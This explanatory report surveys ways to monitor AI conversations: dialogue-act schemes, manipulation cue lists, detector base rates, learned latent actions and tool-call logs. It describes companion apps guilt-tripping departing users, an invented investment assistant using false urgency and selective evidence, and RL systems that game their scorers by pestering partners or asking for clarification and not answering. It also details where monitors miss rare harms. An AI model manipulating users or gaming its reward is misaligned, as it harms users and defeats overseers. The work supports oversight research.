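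Switchboard's coders separated opinions from plain statements by asking whether the listener could have any basis for disputing what was said. They would label "The offer closes at five" a plain statement. If that is a lie, it works largely because the listener has no basis for disputing it, and the label doesn't distinguish it from a true statement.

There is also an international standard, ISO 24617-2. *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2020) describes its current form. Each act has a communicative function, such as question or promise, and a dimension, which is the aspect of the conversation the act serves. There are ten dimensions, including the task itself, taking turns, signalling whether one has understood, correcting a slip of the tongue, and meeting social obligations. The functions form a hierarchy, so an expert can choose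 a precise label where a novice or a program uses a broad one. According to DialogBank's *ISO 24617-2*, a full annotation also records who is speaking to whom and how acts relate to each other, including when one act motivates another.

The standard has no agreed way to classify acts that build a relationship. Bunt and colleagues point out that doctors reassure and encourage their patients, and that such acts also matter in teaching. They considered adding a dimension for managing relationships or leaving these acts to separate lists for particular applications, but had not decided. For anyone overseeing a companion app, these acts may matter most. The second edition does let users add their own labels, so an overseer could include a list of harms and still use the standard.

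Schemes for conversations with machines have mostly focused on the human speaker. Yu and Yu (2019), in *MIDAS, A Dialog Act Annotation Scheme for Open-Domain Human-Machine Spoken Conversations*, argued that earlier schemes assume two speakers who understand each other perfectly. They designed theirs to help a machine that often fails to understand its user. They labelled 24,000 utterances and trained a model that predicts the labels with an F1 of 0.79. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

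*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) labels only the user's turns. It draws on 1,193 public chatbot conversations and sorts what users wanted from the AI into 57 types of request, grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes, from seeking information to talking about the conversation itself. Shelby and colleagues argue that DAMSL and similar schemes miss the purpose of a request, because the label "question" doesn't show whether the user wants a fact, a summary or some code. That criticism is fair from a product designer's standpoint. For an overseer, though, a log coded only this way would show in detail what people asked for but not what the AI did in reply.

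DAMSL, its Switchboard version and the ISO standard can label either party's turns, and a developer can also use such labels to control a machine. In *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), a robot in a group conversation decides whom to address and picks one of five acts: question, statement, acknowledgement, follow-up or answer. A language model then puts the act into words. An overseer would have a label for every turn before anyone heard it, although "question" also covers offers and small talk.

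### The case for a public list

Anybody can read a fixed list, object to an entry, and apply the list to another company's model. Allen and Core (1997), in *Draft of DAMSL*, expected that if projects agreed on common top-level labels, later projects could reuse the annotations of earlier ones. A regulator who wants to know whether one bank's assistant pushes harder than another's also needs a common set of labels.

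In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) gave three language models the same customer-service conversations up to a certain point, asked each for the next turn, and compared the dialogue acts in that turn with those in the human expert's actual reply. On the hardest material, product support calls, the acts chosen by an agent built on GPT-4o matched the expert's with an F1 of only 0.464. This method can compare turns that are worded differently, but it depends on accurate labels. GPT-4o also assigned the labels, and it scored 0.745 with the ISO-based list on a test set labelled by people. Some of the apparent gap between agent and expert is therefore probably labelling error.

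Language models have also made labelling much faster. The students who labelled Switchboard took about half an hour per five-minute call. Petukhova and Kochmar (2025), in *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation*, had GPT-4 turn a list of acts into a decision tree of questions, then had GPT-4o follow the tree for every utterance. They estimate that crowd workers would need 31 hours and about $11 to label 64 short dialogues, compared with under an hour and a half and about $21 for the automated method. The automated method costs more at 2025 prices, but time matters more than money to someone who hopes to step in while a conversation is still going on.

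A model can also write the list of acts. *PEERMATHDIAL* (Yue, Mcglone and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to read 55 conversations among middle-school students solving maths problems, propose a set of acts, and label each student turn. Two experienced maths educators accepted all 50 labels in a random sample. In a further 50 that the model had marked as uncertain, they found 11 mistakes. The educators saw each label before judging it, and accepting a plausible label is easier than choosing the same one independently, so a blind test would probably have found more disagreement. The uncertainty marks were still a good guide to which labels a person should check.

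### Acts that go with later performance

Counting acts is useful only if the counts are related to what happens to the user, and the best evidence that they are comes from two experiments with board games. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people solve one puzzle with an AI assistant and then similar puzzles alone. In the first experiment, 139 people played Connect Four endgames. In the second, 111 people played Othello endgames with the assistant's help in the first round, and another 100 played without AI throughout. The researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, the best next move each time, so its help varied more in form than in quality. A panel of three language models labelled every turn by majority vote.

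People who thought aloud ("If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three") later played better alone in both games. In Othello, the share of a person's turns in which they thought aloud had a rank correlation of +0.36 with their later score, on a scale from −1 to +1. For turns in which they just asked for a solution ("What should I do now?"), the correlation was −0.22. When the assistant named the best move, this was correlated with worse later play (−0.24), and when it described the position, with better later play (+0.23), though the researchers had not planned these two tests in advance.

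Measuring only immediate success would have been misleading. People who asked for solutions did better while they had the assistant (+0.38). Once the assistant was gone, AI users as a group did no better than people who had never had it. The difference was a quarter of a disc on a 64-square board, well within the margin of error. Only those who thought aloud in at least 40% of their turns clearly beat the group without AI, by 1.78 discs.

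None of this proves that thinking aloud helped, because Li and colleagues didn't assign anyone to do it. Attentive players may both talk more about the board and learn more from it. The correlation remained after adjusting for skill measured before the AI was introduced, but this was a weak check because the skill measures barely predicted performance even among people without AI. The researchers did show that a user's act changes the assistant's next one. When they replayed conversations with a user's turn reworded as a request for the next move, the assistant gave more direct answers.

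Agreement between the panel and a human coder varied a great deal from label to label:

| Label | Whose turn | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a solution | User | 0.94 |
| Names the best move | Assistant | 0.81 |
| Acknowledges | User | 0.75 |
| Asks whether a particular move is good | User | 0.73 |
| Asks about a rule or the board | User | 0.65 |
| Thinks aloud | User | 0.62 |
| Describes the position | Assistant | 0.51 |
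| Comments on the exchange or on being lost | User | 0.47 |

Thinking aloud, the label with the strongest link to later performance, is one of the less reliable labels. When the human coder relabelled 65 turns without seeing the earlier codes, their agreement with their own first labels for thinking aloud had a kappa of only 0.40. Thinking aloud is harder to distinguish from other acts than a request for a solution, which has a recognisable form. Many manipulative cues are probably more like thinking aloud in this respect.

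The choice of labels mattered too. An early list included the label "direct instruction", which applied to 99.1% of the assistant's replies in Connect Four. A label that common can't explain why some people learned and others didn't, so the researchers split it. The label for thinking aloud also covered different kinds of turn. Compared with other thinking aloud, turns that proposed a move and asked the assistant to approve it were much more likely to get a direct answer, and turns that asked why something had happened were much less likely to get one.

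### When harm is rare

Automatic labelling works worst on rare labels, and harmful acts are usually rare. When Petukhova and Kochmar tested their method on 260 Switchboard utterances, its F1 was 0.61 with each label weighted by how often it occurs, but 0.23 with all labels weighted equally. The second figure is rough because some labels must have appeared very few times, if at all, in so small a sample, but the gap is large enough to show that the higher score came mainly from the common labels.

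Even a good detector runs into trouble when what it seeks is rare. Take one that catches 76% of harmful turns (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and suppose that one turn in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 turns, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 76 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is:

76 / (76 + 999) ≈ 0.07

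About 7% of the alarms would point to a harmful turn. Catching every harmful turn would raise this only to 9%. Reducing false alarms would help much more. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, the same detector would be right in 76 of 86 alarms.

An overseer who wants only a total can correct for the errors, at least on paper. If the recall and false alarm rate are known, then

true rate = (alarm rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

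Here that gives (0.01075 − 0.01) / (0.76 − 0.01) = 0.001, as it should. But suppose the overseer believes the false alarm rate is 1% when it is really 0.9%. The same alarms then imply a true rate of 0.23%, more than twice the overseer's estimate of 0.1%. A published estimate of how many of an assistant's turns are manipulative is therefore only as reliable as the measurement of how often the detector flags innocent ones.

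### Lists made for harm

General schemes have labels for questions and statements but none for guilt trips. Lists of manipulative cues fill that gap. They go back to the mechanisms of persuasion that El-Sayed and colleagues mapped in 2024, together with the features of a model that contribute to each. El-Sayed and colleagues also discussed classifiers, made by prompting a language model or by training it further, as a way to find manipulation. In plain words, the cues that a coder might look for in an adviser's turns include:

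- False urgency: suggesting that time or supply is running out when it isn't.
- Appeal to guilt: making the person feel that a refusal would wrong somebody.
- Appeal to fear: playing up a danger to push the person towards a choice.
- Social pressure: presenting a choice as what everyone else does.
- False promise: guaranteeing a benefit without any grounds.
- Induced self-doubt: leading the person to distrust their own memory or judgement.
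- Maligning others: turning the person against people they might otherwise listen to.
- Selective evidence: choosing true facts so that together they mislead.

Akpinar and colleagues' eight psychological risk factors are another list of this type, focused on harm to mental health. A list of definitions can't show how often models use such cues or whether the cues change what anyone does.

Coders need more information or judgement to label a cue than to apply a general label. "The offer closes at five" is plainly a statement, but to call it false urgency, the coder also needs the product record. A model that reads only the conversation can at best label the turn "urgency". Labelling an appeal to guilt takes no outside facts, but the coder must judge how a person would take the words, and coders will disagree about that more often than about whether a turn is a question.

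Harm lists also leave out harmless turns, which makes their counts hard to interpret. Forty false deadlines in a month might be nearly all the deadlines an assistant mentioned or a tiny fraction of them. An overseer can find out which by labelling every deadline under a general scheme and then marking the false ones.

### The same words in another place

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, have a more basic objection to labelling. Emanuel Schegloff held that what a turn does depends on its position in the conversation as well as its wording. People say "Hello?" at the start of a phone call to answer the ring, but after a long silence in the middle of the call they say it to check whether the other person is still there. N. J. Enfield and Jack Sidnell go further and doubt that listeners sort turns into types at all. They think people respond to the particulars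 of what somebody said, and use a word like "complaint" or "offer" mainly when someone has to account for what was said.

Core and Allen's difficulty labelling commitments supports Schegloff. Their coders kept meeting exchanges in which one person said they would send the train through Corning and a second speaker said "okay". The "okay" could accept the plan or merely show that the second speaker was following, and several labels depended on which it was. Core and Allen suggested that coders count the plan as accepted unless the second speaker went on to reject or question it. That would make coders more consistent, but a monitor that has to decide whether to block a turn can't wait for the rest of the conversation.

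Labelling a reply to a goodbye depends in large part on where the reply comes in the conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six companion apps say when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the users, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". After GPT-4o and an app had exchanged four pairs of messages, the researchers' system sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the authors coded the app's reply. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app.

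Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was highest for PolyBuzz (59%) and Talkie (57%) and lowest for Chai (13.5%), with Replika and Character.ai in between. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies contained a manipulative tactic. The headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the rate to 31%.

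The coders sorted the replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The most common, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user with questions (20%), tempted the user with a reason to stay (16%), or used the language of physical restraint, as in "No, you're not going" (13%). In 3%, the chatbot carried on as though the user hadn't said goodbye. This last tactic has no distinctive wording. A cheerful question about the user's weekend is friendly in the middle of a chat, but it ignores the user if it follows a goodbye.

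De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages after the neutral farewell and 3.60 more after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The other four tactics also kept people longer than the neutral farewell. Because the experiment didn't test the same sentences earlier in the chat, it can't show how much of their effect depends on being sent in reply to a goodbye.

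A fixed list can survive Schegloff's objection if its definitions mention a turn's position. For example, a coder who sees both turns can use the label "Continues as if the user had not said goodbye". The ISO standard links acts to each other for similar reasons. But someone has to think of the positions in advance. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found an explicit goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them, so a monitor built around goodbyes would have nothing to examine in most conversations. Enfield and Sidnell's doubt matters less to an overseer than it might to a psychologist, because if people use labels mainly to hold a speaker to account, they are doing something close to an overseer's job.

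### Coding the investment conversation

The table labels each of the assistant's turns twice, once from a general scheme and once from the list of cues. For each turn, the third column shows an honest turn that would receive the same general label.

| Turn | General label | Honest turn with the same label | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: three favourable figures | Inform | The same figures, plus the fund's fall in its worst year | Selective evidence |
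| A2: "Do you want to still be renting at fifty?" | Question | "When will you need this money?" | Appeal to fear, arguably |
| A3: the offer closes at five | Inform | "There's no deadline, so ring your sister first" | False urgency |
| A4: "Done" | Inform | "Done", after the user has talked to her | None |

In the second column, the assistant informs, asks, informs and informs again. An adviser who gave the full picture and told the user to take their time would get the same labels. A general scheme therefore misses the influence completely, even if coders agree on every label and kappa is 1. The full ISO standard does a little better, because a coder could note that A3 motivated the user's "Fine, do it". That note connects the deadline to the decision but doesn't show that the deadline is false.

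The cues separate the two conversations at A1 and A3, but only if the coder knows the fund's history and the terms of the offer. A2 would remain a matter of opinion. A label that took account of position, such as "pushes again after the user hesitates", might catch both A2 and A3, since they come straight after a hesitation, much as the companion apps' tactics come straight after a goodbye. A coder could apply this label without knowing anything about the fund. But it would also flag an honest adviser who answered a hesitation by mentioning a real deadline, so it is better for choosing which conversations to read than for blocking.

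Any list, however long, covers only what its writers thought of. If the assistant had added the compliment "You strike me as someone who makes their own decisions", a coder working from the eight cues would have had to use one that didn't quite fit or leave the remark unmarked.

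## Latent actions: units learned from data

A program can also learn a list of acts from conversations. It trains on thousands of transcripts to find a set of codes, called latent actions, and can reproduce what a speaker said next from one code, often together with the conversation so far. A system that chooses a code before writing each reply can keep a record of that choice.

Engineers developed latent actions mainly to train better booking agents and negotiators. They might also give an overseer labels for tactics that nobody thought to include in a list of actions.

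### Too few acts or too many words

*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) criticizes both of the usual ways to define a dialogue system's actions. A hand-written list of acts can cover train times and hotel prices, but it cannot cover more complicated conversations.

The alternative was to let a neural network write its replies word by word and to treat every word as an action. Suppose such a system has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and takes eight turns of 15 words each. It makes 120 choices, each among 1,000 words, and training must work out which choices helped from a single reward at the end. The reward also doesn't penalize bad grammar, and earlier researchers had found that this kind of training soon produced incomprehensible replies.

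### First a code, then the words

The 2019 method puts a code, z, between the context c (the conversation so far) and the response x. One part of the network, the encoder, reads the context and gives each possible code a probability. Another part, the decoder, turns the selected code into words. The probability of a response becomes a product:

p(x | c) = p(x | z) × p(z | c)

Strictly, this is the probability of producing the response through one particular code. The full probability is the sum of these probabilities over every code that could produce the response. The decoder receives only the code and not the conversation, so the code must contain all the information needed to produce the response.

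In the most successful version, a code consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each. That allows 20¹⁰ codes, or about 10¹³, although the network has to learn only 200 separate values. Most codes never occur in training. One of the datasets has 8,438 training conversations, and even if each had 100 turns, fewer than one code in ten million could occur.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns from conversations between people by trying to reproduce their replies. It maximises

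E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL[p(z | c) ‖ p(z)]

where E is an average over codes drawn from the encoder. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the human reply from the code. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it penalises the encoder for straying from an even spread over all the codes. The weight β is only 0.01, but without the penalty the system's final reward in a negotiation game was 4.23 instead of 7.27. Zhao and colleagues explain that the encoder otherwise enters the second stage too sure of its choices to try others.

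The second stage is reinforcement learning. Write J for the reward the system can expect, and ∇J for the direction in which to adjust its parameters to raise J. If every word is an action, then

∇J = E[ Σₜ Σⱼ Rₜⱼ ∇ log p(wₜⱼ | earlier words, cₜ) ]

For each word j of each turn t, training makes that word more likely in proportion to R, the reward that followed it, measured against a typical reward. A word followed by a worse result than usual becomes less likely. If the code is the action, then

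∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log p(zₜ | cₜ) ]

Training now makes one adjustment per turn instead of summing over words, so the eight-turn conversation contains eight choices to credit or blame rather than 120. Only the encoder changes, so the decoder keeps the language patterns it learned from people.

### Bookings, hats and balls

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. MultiWoz is a collection of conversations about hotels, trains, restaurants and similar services. A conversation counts as a success if the system recommends something suitable and gives all the information the user asked for. In DealOrNoDeal, two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Perplexity measures how badly a system predicts what people say. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the system is choosing between at each step of a human reply, so lower perplexity means more human-like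 language.

| Task and type of action | Result before reinforcement | Result after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWoz, words | 61% | 79% | 3.98 | 17.11 |
| MultiWoz, latent actions | 57% | 79% | 4.05 | 5.22 |
| DealOrNoDeal, words | 3.75 points | 7.61 points | 5.23 | 8.23 |
| DealOrNoDeal, latent actions | 2.65 points | 7.27 points | 5.35 | 6.14 |

On MultiWoz the two systems succeeded equally often, but only one still wrote normal English. The word-level system had learned to exploit the scoring program by listing train numbers, days and places one after another. This worked partly because the researchers replayed recorded conversations, in which the user's next line stayed the same whatever the system had just said. For the same reason, the 79% success rate doesn't show that either system would satisfy a live customer.

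In the negotiation game the partner did respond, but it was another program, and the word-level system learned to exploit a weakness in it. In one game the system said "I need the hat and ball" three times. The partner refused, said it had to have the hat, and then gave in. Over training, the number of different responses the word-level system used across all the test games fell from 109 to 5, while the number for the latent-action system rose from 58 to 202. The word-level system scored slightly more points. The latent-action system asked about the partner's preferences, varied its offers and sometimes insisted on the items worth most to it.

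Engineers will welcome the greater variety, but overseers might have mixed feelings about it. Anyone can read five responses and see that the system is pestering its partner, but pressure is harder to spot in 202 different responses. Leaving the decoder unchanged also keeps the replies fluent without making them honest, since a sentence like "The offer closes at five" can be fluent and false.

### What a code captures

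The encoder in the 2019 method computes its code from the context alone, so Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) suspected in *LAVA* that the code might describe the system's situation rather than its response. A code could then mean "the customer wants a cheap hotel" when the designers hoped for something like "offer to book".

To fix this, Lubis and colleagues learned the codes from the replies. A first network compresses each human reply into a code and rebuilds the reply from it. The encoder that reads the context is then trained to stay close to those codes. The training formula replaces the uniform distribution p(z) with q(z | x), the distribution over codes computed from the actual reply. Success on MultiWoz rose to 83%, compared with 78% when they reran the 2019 method. They still described a lack of interpretability and controllability as a major challenge for this family of models.

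*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about latent actions learned from video. Two successive frames may differ because somebody acted or because of irrelevant noise, and the code may capture either. Transcripts also differ in ways that aren't actions, such as the topic or a company's house style. If an overseer finds that one code often appears before customers lose money, the code may represent a sales tactic, or it may only mark talk about risky funds.

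### One action per utterance

Large language models already write good English, so researchers wanted to steer them without changing the model itself. *Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a small network, called a planner, to Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat and leaving all of the model's own parameters unchanged. Before each reply, the planner takes the model's own numerical summary of the conversation and produces a vector of 64 numbers, which is the action. A fixed matrix expands this vector into two artificial tokens that correspond to no word. The system puts these tokens in front of the conversation, where they influence the model's reply.

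The planner first learned to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The researchers then recorded 10,000 short simulated conversations with random variations in the vector and used reinforcement learning to find which variations earned higher scores. This last step took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

Li and colleagues tested the planner on Sotopia, a platform where two models play characters with private goals and secrets in scenarios such as negotiation and persuasion. GPT-4 rated the conversations on seven criteria, including whether the character reached its goal, kept its secrets and stayed on good terms with the other. With the unsteered Llama-2 as its partner, the model scored 3.24 without the planner and 3.59 with it. GPT-4 scored 3.53 in the same role, but its difference from the steered model is well within the margin of error. The improvement over the unsteered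 model is clearer, especially with the newer Llama-3 as the partner, where the score rose from 3.25 to 3.73. They note that all the speakers were models and that conclusions about people would need further tests.

When actions are represented as vectors, an overseer has no natural way to count how often the system performed a given action, because two turns will hardly ever have the same 64 numbers. An analyst could group nearby vectors, but would have to choose how close they must be to count as the same action.

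He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues*, used a codebook, a finite set of latent actions. They learned it from transcripts of two kinds of conversation, one in which a helper gives emotional support and another in which a persuader asks for a donation to Save the Children. For emotional support the codebook has 24 entries, each of them a vector. An encoder reads an utterance and gives the entries 24 weights that add up to 1, and the latent action is the weighted average:

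z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + … + w₂₄Z₂₄

Here Z₁ to Z₂₄ are the entries and w₁ to w₂₄ are their weights. A reply that sympathises and then makes a suggestion can therefore draw on two entries at once. Next, a planner learns to predict the weights from the conversation so far, before there is any reply. Reinforcement learning then improves the planner's choices, using rewards that ChatGPT assigned by judging each turn.

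With this planner, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters succeeded in 90% of the simulated emotional support conversations, compared with 56% for a planner that chose from a predefined list of strategies. For donations the figures were closer, at 79.5% and 74.5%. ChatGPT decided what counted as success, but human judges who compared 50 emotional support conversations also preferred the learned codes, choosing them in 68% of cases and the predefined list in 10%.

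The human judges also found that the system was worse at exploring people's problems than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. The system lost 32% of those comparisons and won 6%. It tended to offer suggestions as soon as people had introduced their problem. He and colleagues think that this may raise the automatic score while making the help less useful in practice.

The rewards for persuasion are more concerning. ChatGPT classed the user's state after each turn as reject, neutral, positive or donate, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0.1 and 1, so agreement to donate earned the highest reward however the persuader obtained it. If the planner had come to rely on guilt, a log of its choices would show only that it picked certain numbers more often.

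### One action per token

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, built a system called CoLA that selects a code before every token. The codes come from an inverse dynamics model, an idea borrowed from robotics, where a program watches a change and infers which action caused it. In CoLA the change is the arrival of the next token. Training goes through four steps:

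1. The inverse dynamics model sees the text so far and the next token, and assigns a code to that step.
2. A second model, the language world model, sees the text so far and the code, and has to predict the token. There are far fewer codes than tokens, so a code cannot simply name the token. It has to settle whatever the text so far has left open.
3. A third model, the policy, learns to predict the code from the text so far. CoLA needs it because in real use the next token doesn't exist yet, so the inverse dynamics model has nothing to work from.
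4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy and leaves the world model alone.

To write text, CoLA repeats two operations:

aₜ ~ π(a | x₁ … xₜ), then xₜ₊₁ = f(x₁ … xₜ, aₜ)

The policy π draws a code, and the world model f outputs the token to which it assigns the highest probability given that code. All the variety in CoLA's output therefore comes from the choice of codes. Unlike the 2019 decoder, the world model also takes the text so far as input, so the same code can produce "five" in one sentence and "sister" in another. This means a code has to be interpreted in context.

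Jia and colleagues built CoLA on Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model trained on tokens. After reinforcement learning, CoLA solved 42.4% of 500 maths problems, compared with 38.2% for the token-level model. In a simulated household where the model must find and move objects, CoLA scored 77.9 on familiar types of task and the token-level model scored 68.6. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the difference between them is more informative than their absolute scores.

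Developers often reward a chatbot using an imperfect automatic judge, and they add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour so that it can't exploit the judge's mistakes. In a test closer to an overseer's concerns, Jia and colleagues removed the penalty. When asked to find the longest river in Africa, CoLA named the Nile, but the token-level model replied that it would like to clarify what "the longest river in Africa" meant. It had learned that requests for clarification scored well and had largely stopped answering. Across four types of content, GPT-4 preferred CoLA's replies without the penalty to those with it in about 53% of comparisons, compared with 3.5% for the token-level model.

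Jia and colleagues attribute this partly to the world model, which training cannot alter. The result is encouraging about faults that ruin an answer but less informative about manipulation, because the world model learned from a lot of human writing and can presumably produce a sales pitch as easily as a factual statement.

### A codebook of 128

In January 2026, *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (Li, Lang and colleagues) extended the approach to chatbots that discuss pictures. It used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which normally chooses each token from about 152,000. The paper's system chooses from 128 codes instead. It has the same three parts as CoLA: an inverse dynamics model that infers codes from the token that follows, a world model that turns codes into tokens, and a policy that reinforcement learning adjusts.

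Text that comes with matching pictures is scarce, and a codebook learned from too little data may lack codes for unfamiliar conversations. The researchers therefore added a large body of ordinary web text. To use it, they trained another component to estimate, from text alone, what the model's internal representation would have been with a matching picture. Without this text, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.893 to 0.865.

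The scores come from a language model that rated each reply from 1 to 10 and compared it with a reference reply. In role-play and personalised conversation, latent actions beat token-level training by an average of 4%, although they did slightly worse in a few individual comparisons. With latent actions, the model also tried more varied replies during training. Training took 8% longer, and using the finished model took 13% longer.

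Li and colleagues say that their latent actions lack interpretability. They don't know what concepts the codes capture or how the codes relate to behaviour that people would recognise. The codes may be hard to interpret partly because they don't come from conversations. Li and colleagues' system learned its codes from picture captions, news, Wikipedia and web pages, and CoLA learned its codes from web text, computer code and mathematics. Such codes may well reflect grammar or subject matter more than anything an overseer would call an action. The codebooks of He and colleagues did come from conversations in which one side tries to comfort or persuade the other, although ChatGPT generated most of the persuasion transcripts.

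### How much text a latent action covers

The term "latent action" can refer to units of very different sizes. The 2019 method selects one set of ten values for a whole turn, while the multimodal system selects one code for every token. The multimodal system's replies average about 200 tokens, so an average reply has about 200 latent actions.

Choosing from a codebook of 128 is much simpler than choosing from a vocabulary of 152,000, but the number of choices stays the same. Li and colleagues confirm that their sequence of latent actions is exactly as long as the reply. Training must still divide the credit for a good or bad result among about 200 steps, which was one of the two problems Zhao and colleagues set out to solve.

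There is also a size between the token and the turn. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, wanted to make AI agents cheaper to run. They searched agents' past outputs for stretches of text that recur often and that nearly always continue in the same way. They measured the second property by entropy:

H(s) = −Σ p(w | s) log₂ p(w | s)

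Here p(w | s) is how often the word w follows the stretch s. H is 0 if the same word always follows, and 3 if eight words follow equally often. Each stretch that passes gets its own new symbol, which the model learns to use in place of the text. On a quiz that required web searches, this shortened an eight-billion-parameter model's output by 27% and raised its score from 67 to 80.

The method leaves search queries and other unpredictable content in plain words. Huang and colleagues warn that if the entropy limit is too loose, a symbol can replace the query itself, and the search fails. Their symbols are easier to look up than the other latent actions because each one stands for a known piece of text.

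The table shows what each approach would record for A3 in the investment conversation, "The offer closes at five today."

| Unit | Record of A3 |
|---|---|
| One set of variables per turn | Ten numbers from 1 to 20 |
| One vector per turn | 64 decimal numbers |
| One mixture of codes per turn | 24 weights that add up to 1 |
| One code per token | About eight numbers from 1 to 128 |
| One symbol per recurring stretch | Perhaps a symbol for "The offer closes", then "at five today" in words |

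The sentence is false because of what its words mean together and because the product record shows no deadline. If each token gets its own code, none of the eight codes represents the lie by itself. An overseer would have to interpret the whole sequence of codes, and reading the sentence would be quicker.

### Coding the investment conversation

Some of these systems cannot code a conversation they did not write. The best version of the 2019 encoder reads only the context, so it would output the code it would have used for its own reply, whatever the assistant said. The planner in Dialogue Action Tokens has the same limitation. The encoder of He and colleagues reads finished utterances, so it best suits an overseer with transcripts from an ordinary chatbot.

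Suppose an overseer trained such an encoder on an investment company's transcripts, with a codebook of 24 codes, and recorded the code with the largest weight for each turn. The numbers and matching turns below are invented.

| Turn | Code | Other turns with the same code |
|---|---|---|
| A1: three favourable figures | 8 | Summaries of other funds, some with their losses and some without |
| A2: "Do you want to still be renting at fifty?" | 19 | "When do you hope to retire?", "Where do you see yourself in ten years?" |
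| A3: the offer closes at five | 3 | Real deadlines, the opening hours of the helpline |
| A4: "Done" | 11 | "All set", "Your new card is on its way" |

The record of the conversation is 8, 19, 3, 11. The numbers have no order, and a second training run could give the same turns different ones. To find out what 19 means, an analyst would have to read the turns in the last column and think of a name for them. He et al. print examples that make this look feasible. Their code 5 covers greetings, and under code 14 the helper sympathises and asks for a recent example. But under both 15 and 19 the helper reassures people that their feelings are understandable, and three chosen examples per code can't show the less typical cases. Whether people can name codes reliably has to be tested.

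A3 shows a limit that more reading would not remove. The encoder sees only the utterance, so it gives a false deadline and a real one the same code if the wording is the same. Giving the encoder the product record as well might not help, because training rewards a code for helping to reproduce the words, which are the same whether or not the deadline exists. An overseer would still have to check the turns under code 3 against the record, just as with a label such as "urgency".

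The strongest point in favour of learned codes is that they might capture the compliment that fitted none of the eight manipulative cues, "You strike me as someone who makes their own decisions." Under code 17, He and colleagues found replies telling people that their frustration shows how dedicated they are to their work or their home. These replies are meant kindly, but like the compliment, they credit the listener with a flattering quality while the listener is deciding what to do. If the company's assistant often gave such compliments before a sale, training might give them a code, and an analyst who checked which codes tend to precede transfers could find it without looking for flattery.

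That depends on the tactic being common. Training improves the codebook's average performance over all the text, and a tactic that appears in one turn in 1,000 hardly affects that average. With only 24 codes, or even 128, a rare tactic would probably share a code with something frequent and harmless. Learned codes are therefore better suited to finding a product's common habits than to catching an occasional lie.

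If the assistant were also built around such a codebook, the overseer could see the planner's choice before the user saw the reply. A monitor could pause whenever code 3 directly followed a hesitation, and check the product record before letting A3 through. Forbidding code 3 altogether would be a mistake, because the assistant could then no longer mention real deadlines or tell anyone when the helpline opens. The code would be of little use at A4, because "Done" gets code 11 whether the assistant has moved 8,000 pounds, eight pounds or failed to move anything.

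## Action logs: recording what the AI does through tools

The assistant's last word in the invented conversation, "Done", was a true assertion under the first unit examined, an "inform" under the second and code 11 under the third. None of these labels shows whether 8,000 pounds moved, but an action log does, because it records the transfer itself. For this reason, many people who build or secure AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through other software, use the tool call as their unit. On their view, an AI acts only when it makes something happen outside the conversation.

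*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the moment of the tool call as the fundamental unit of analysis. Its definition covers any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, retrieve or send something. Looking up a balance therefore counts as well as moving the money, because both must be authorised. Logging lookups also helps an overseer who worries about persuasion, because they show what information the AI had when it spoke.

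### One entry, field by field

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of an agent's work by its type, input, output, time and context, such as whether anyone approved it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a similar audit trail that also links each action to the request that triggered it and records the agent's reasoning. Such a log might contain the following entry for A4.

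| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked | The account holder, through the app's assistant |
| Tool | Transfer between funds |
| Arguments | 8,000 pounds, from the stable fund to the risky fund |
| Result | Completed, with a reference number |
| Approval | The account holder: "Fine, do it" |
| Time | 16:41:09 |
| Earlier step | The approval, at 16:41:04 |

A tool call's arguments show whether a transfer was for 8,000 pounds or eight, and the result shows whether it went through. Yu's design writes one record before the tool runs and another if the tool fails, so a crash halfway through still leaves evidence of the attempt.

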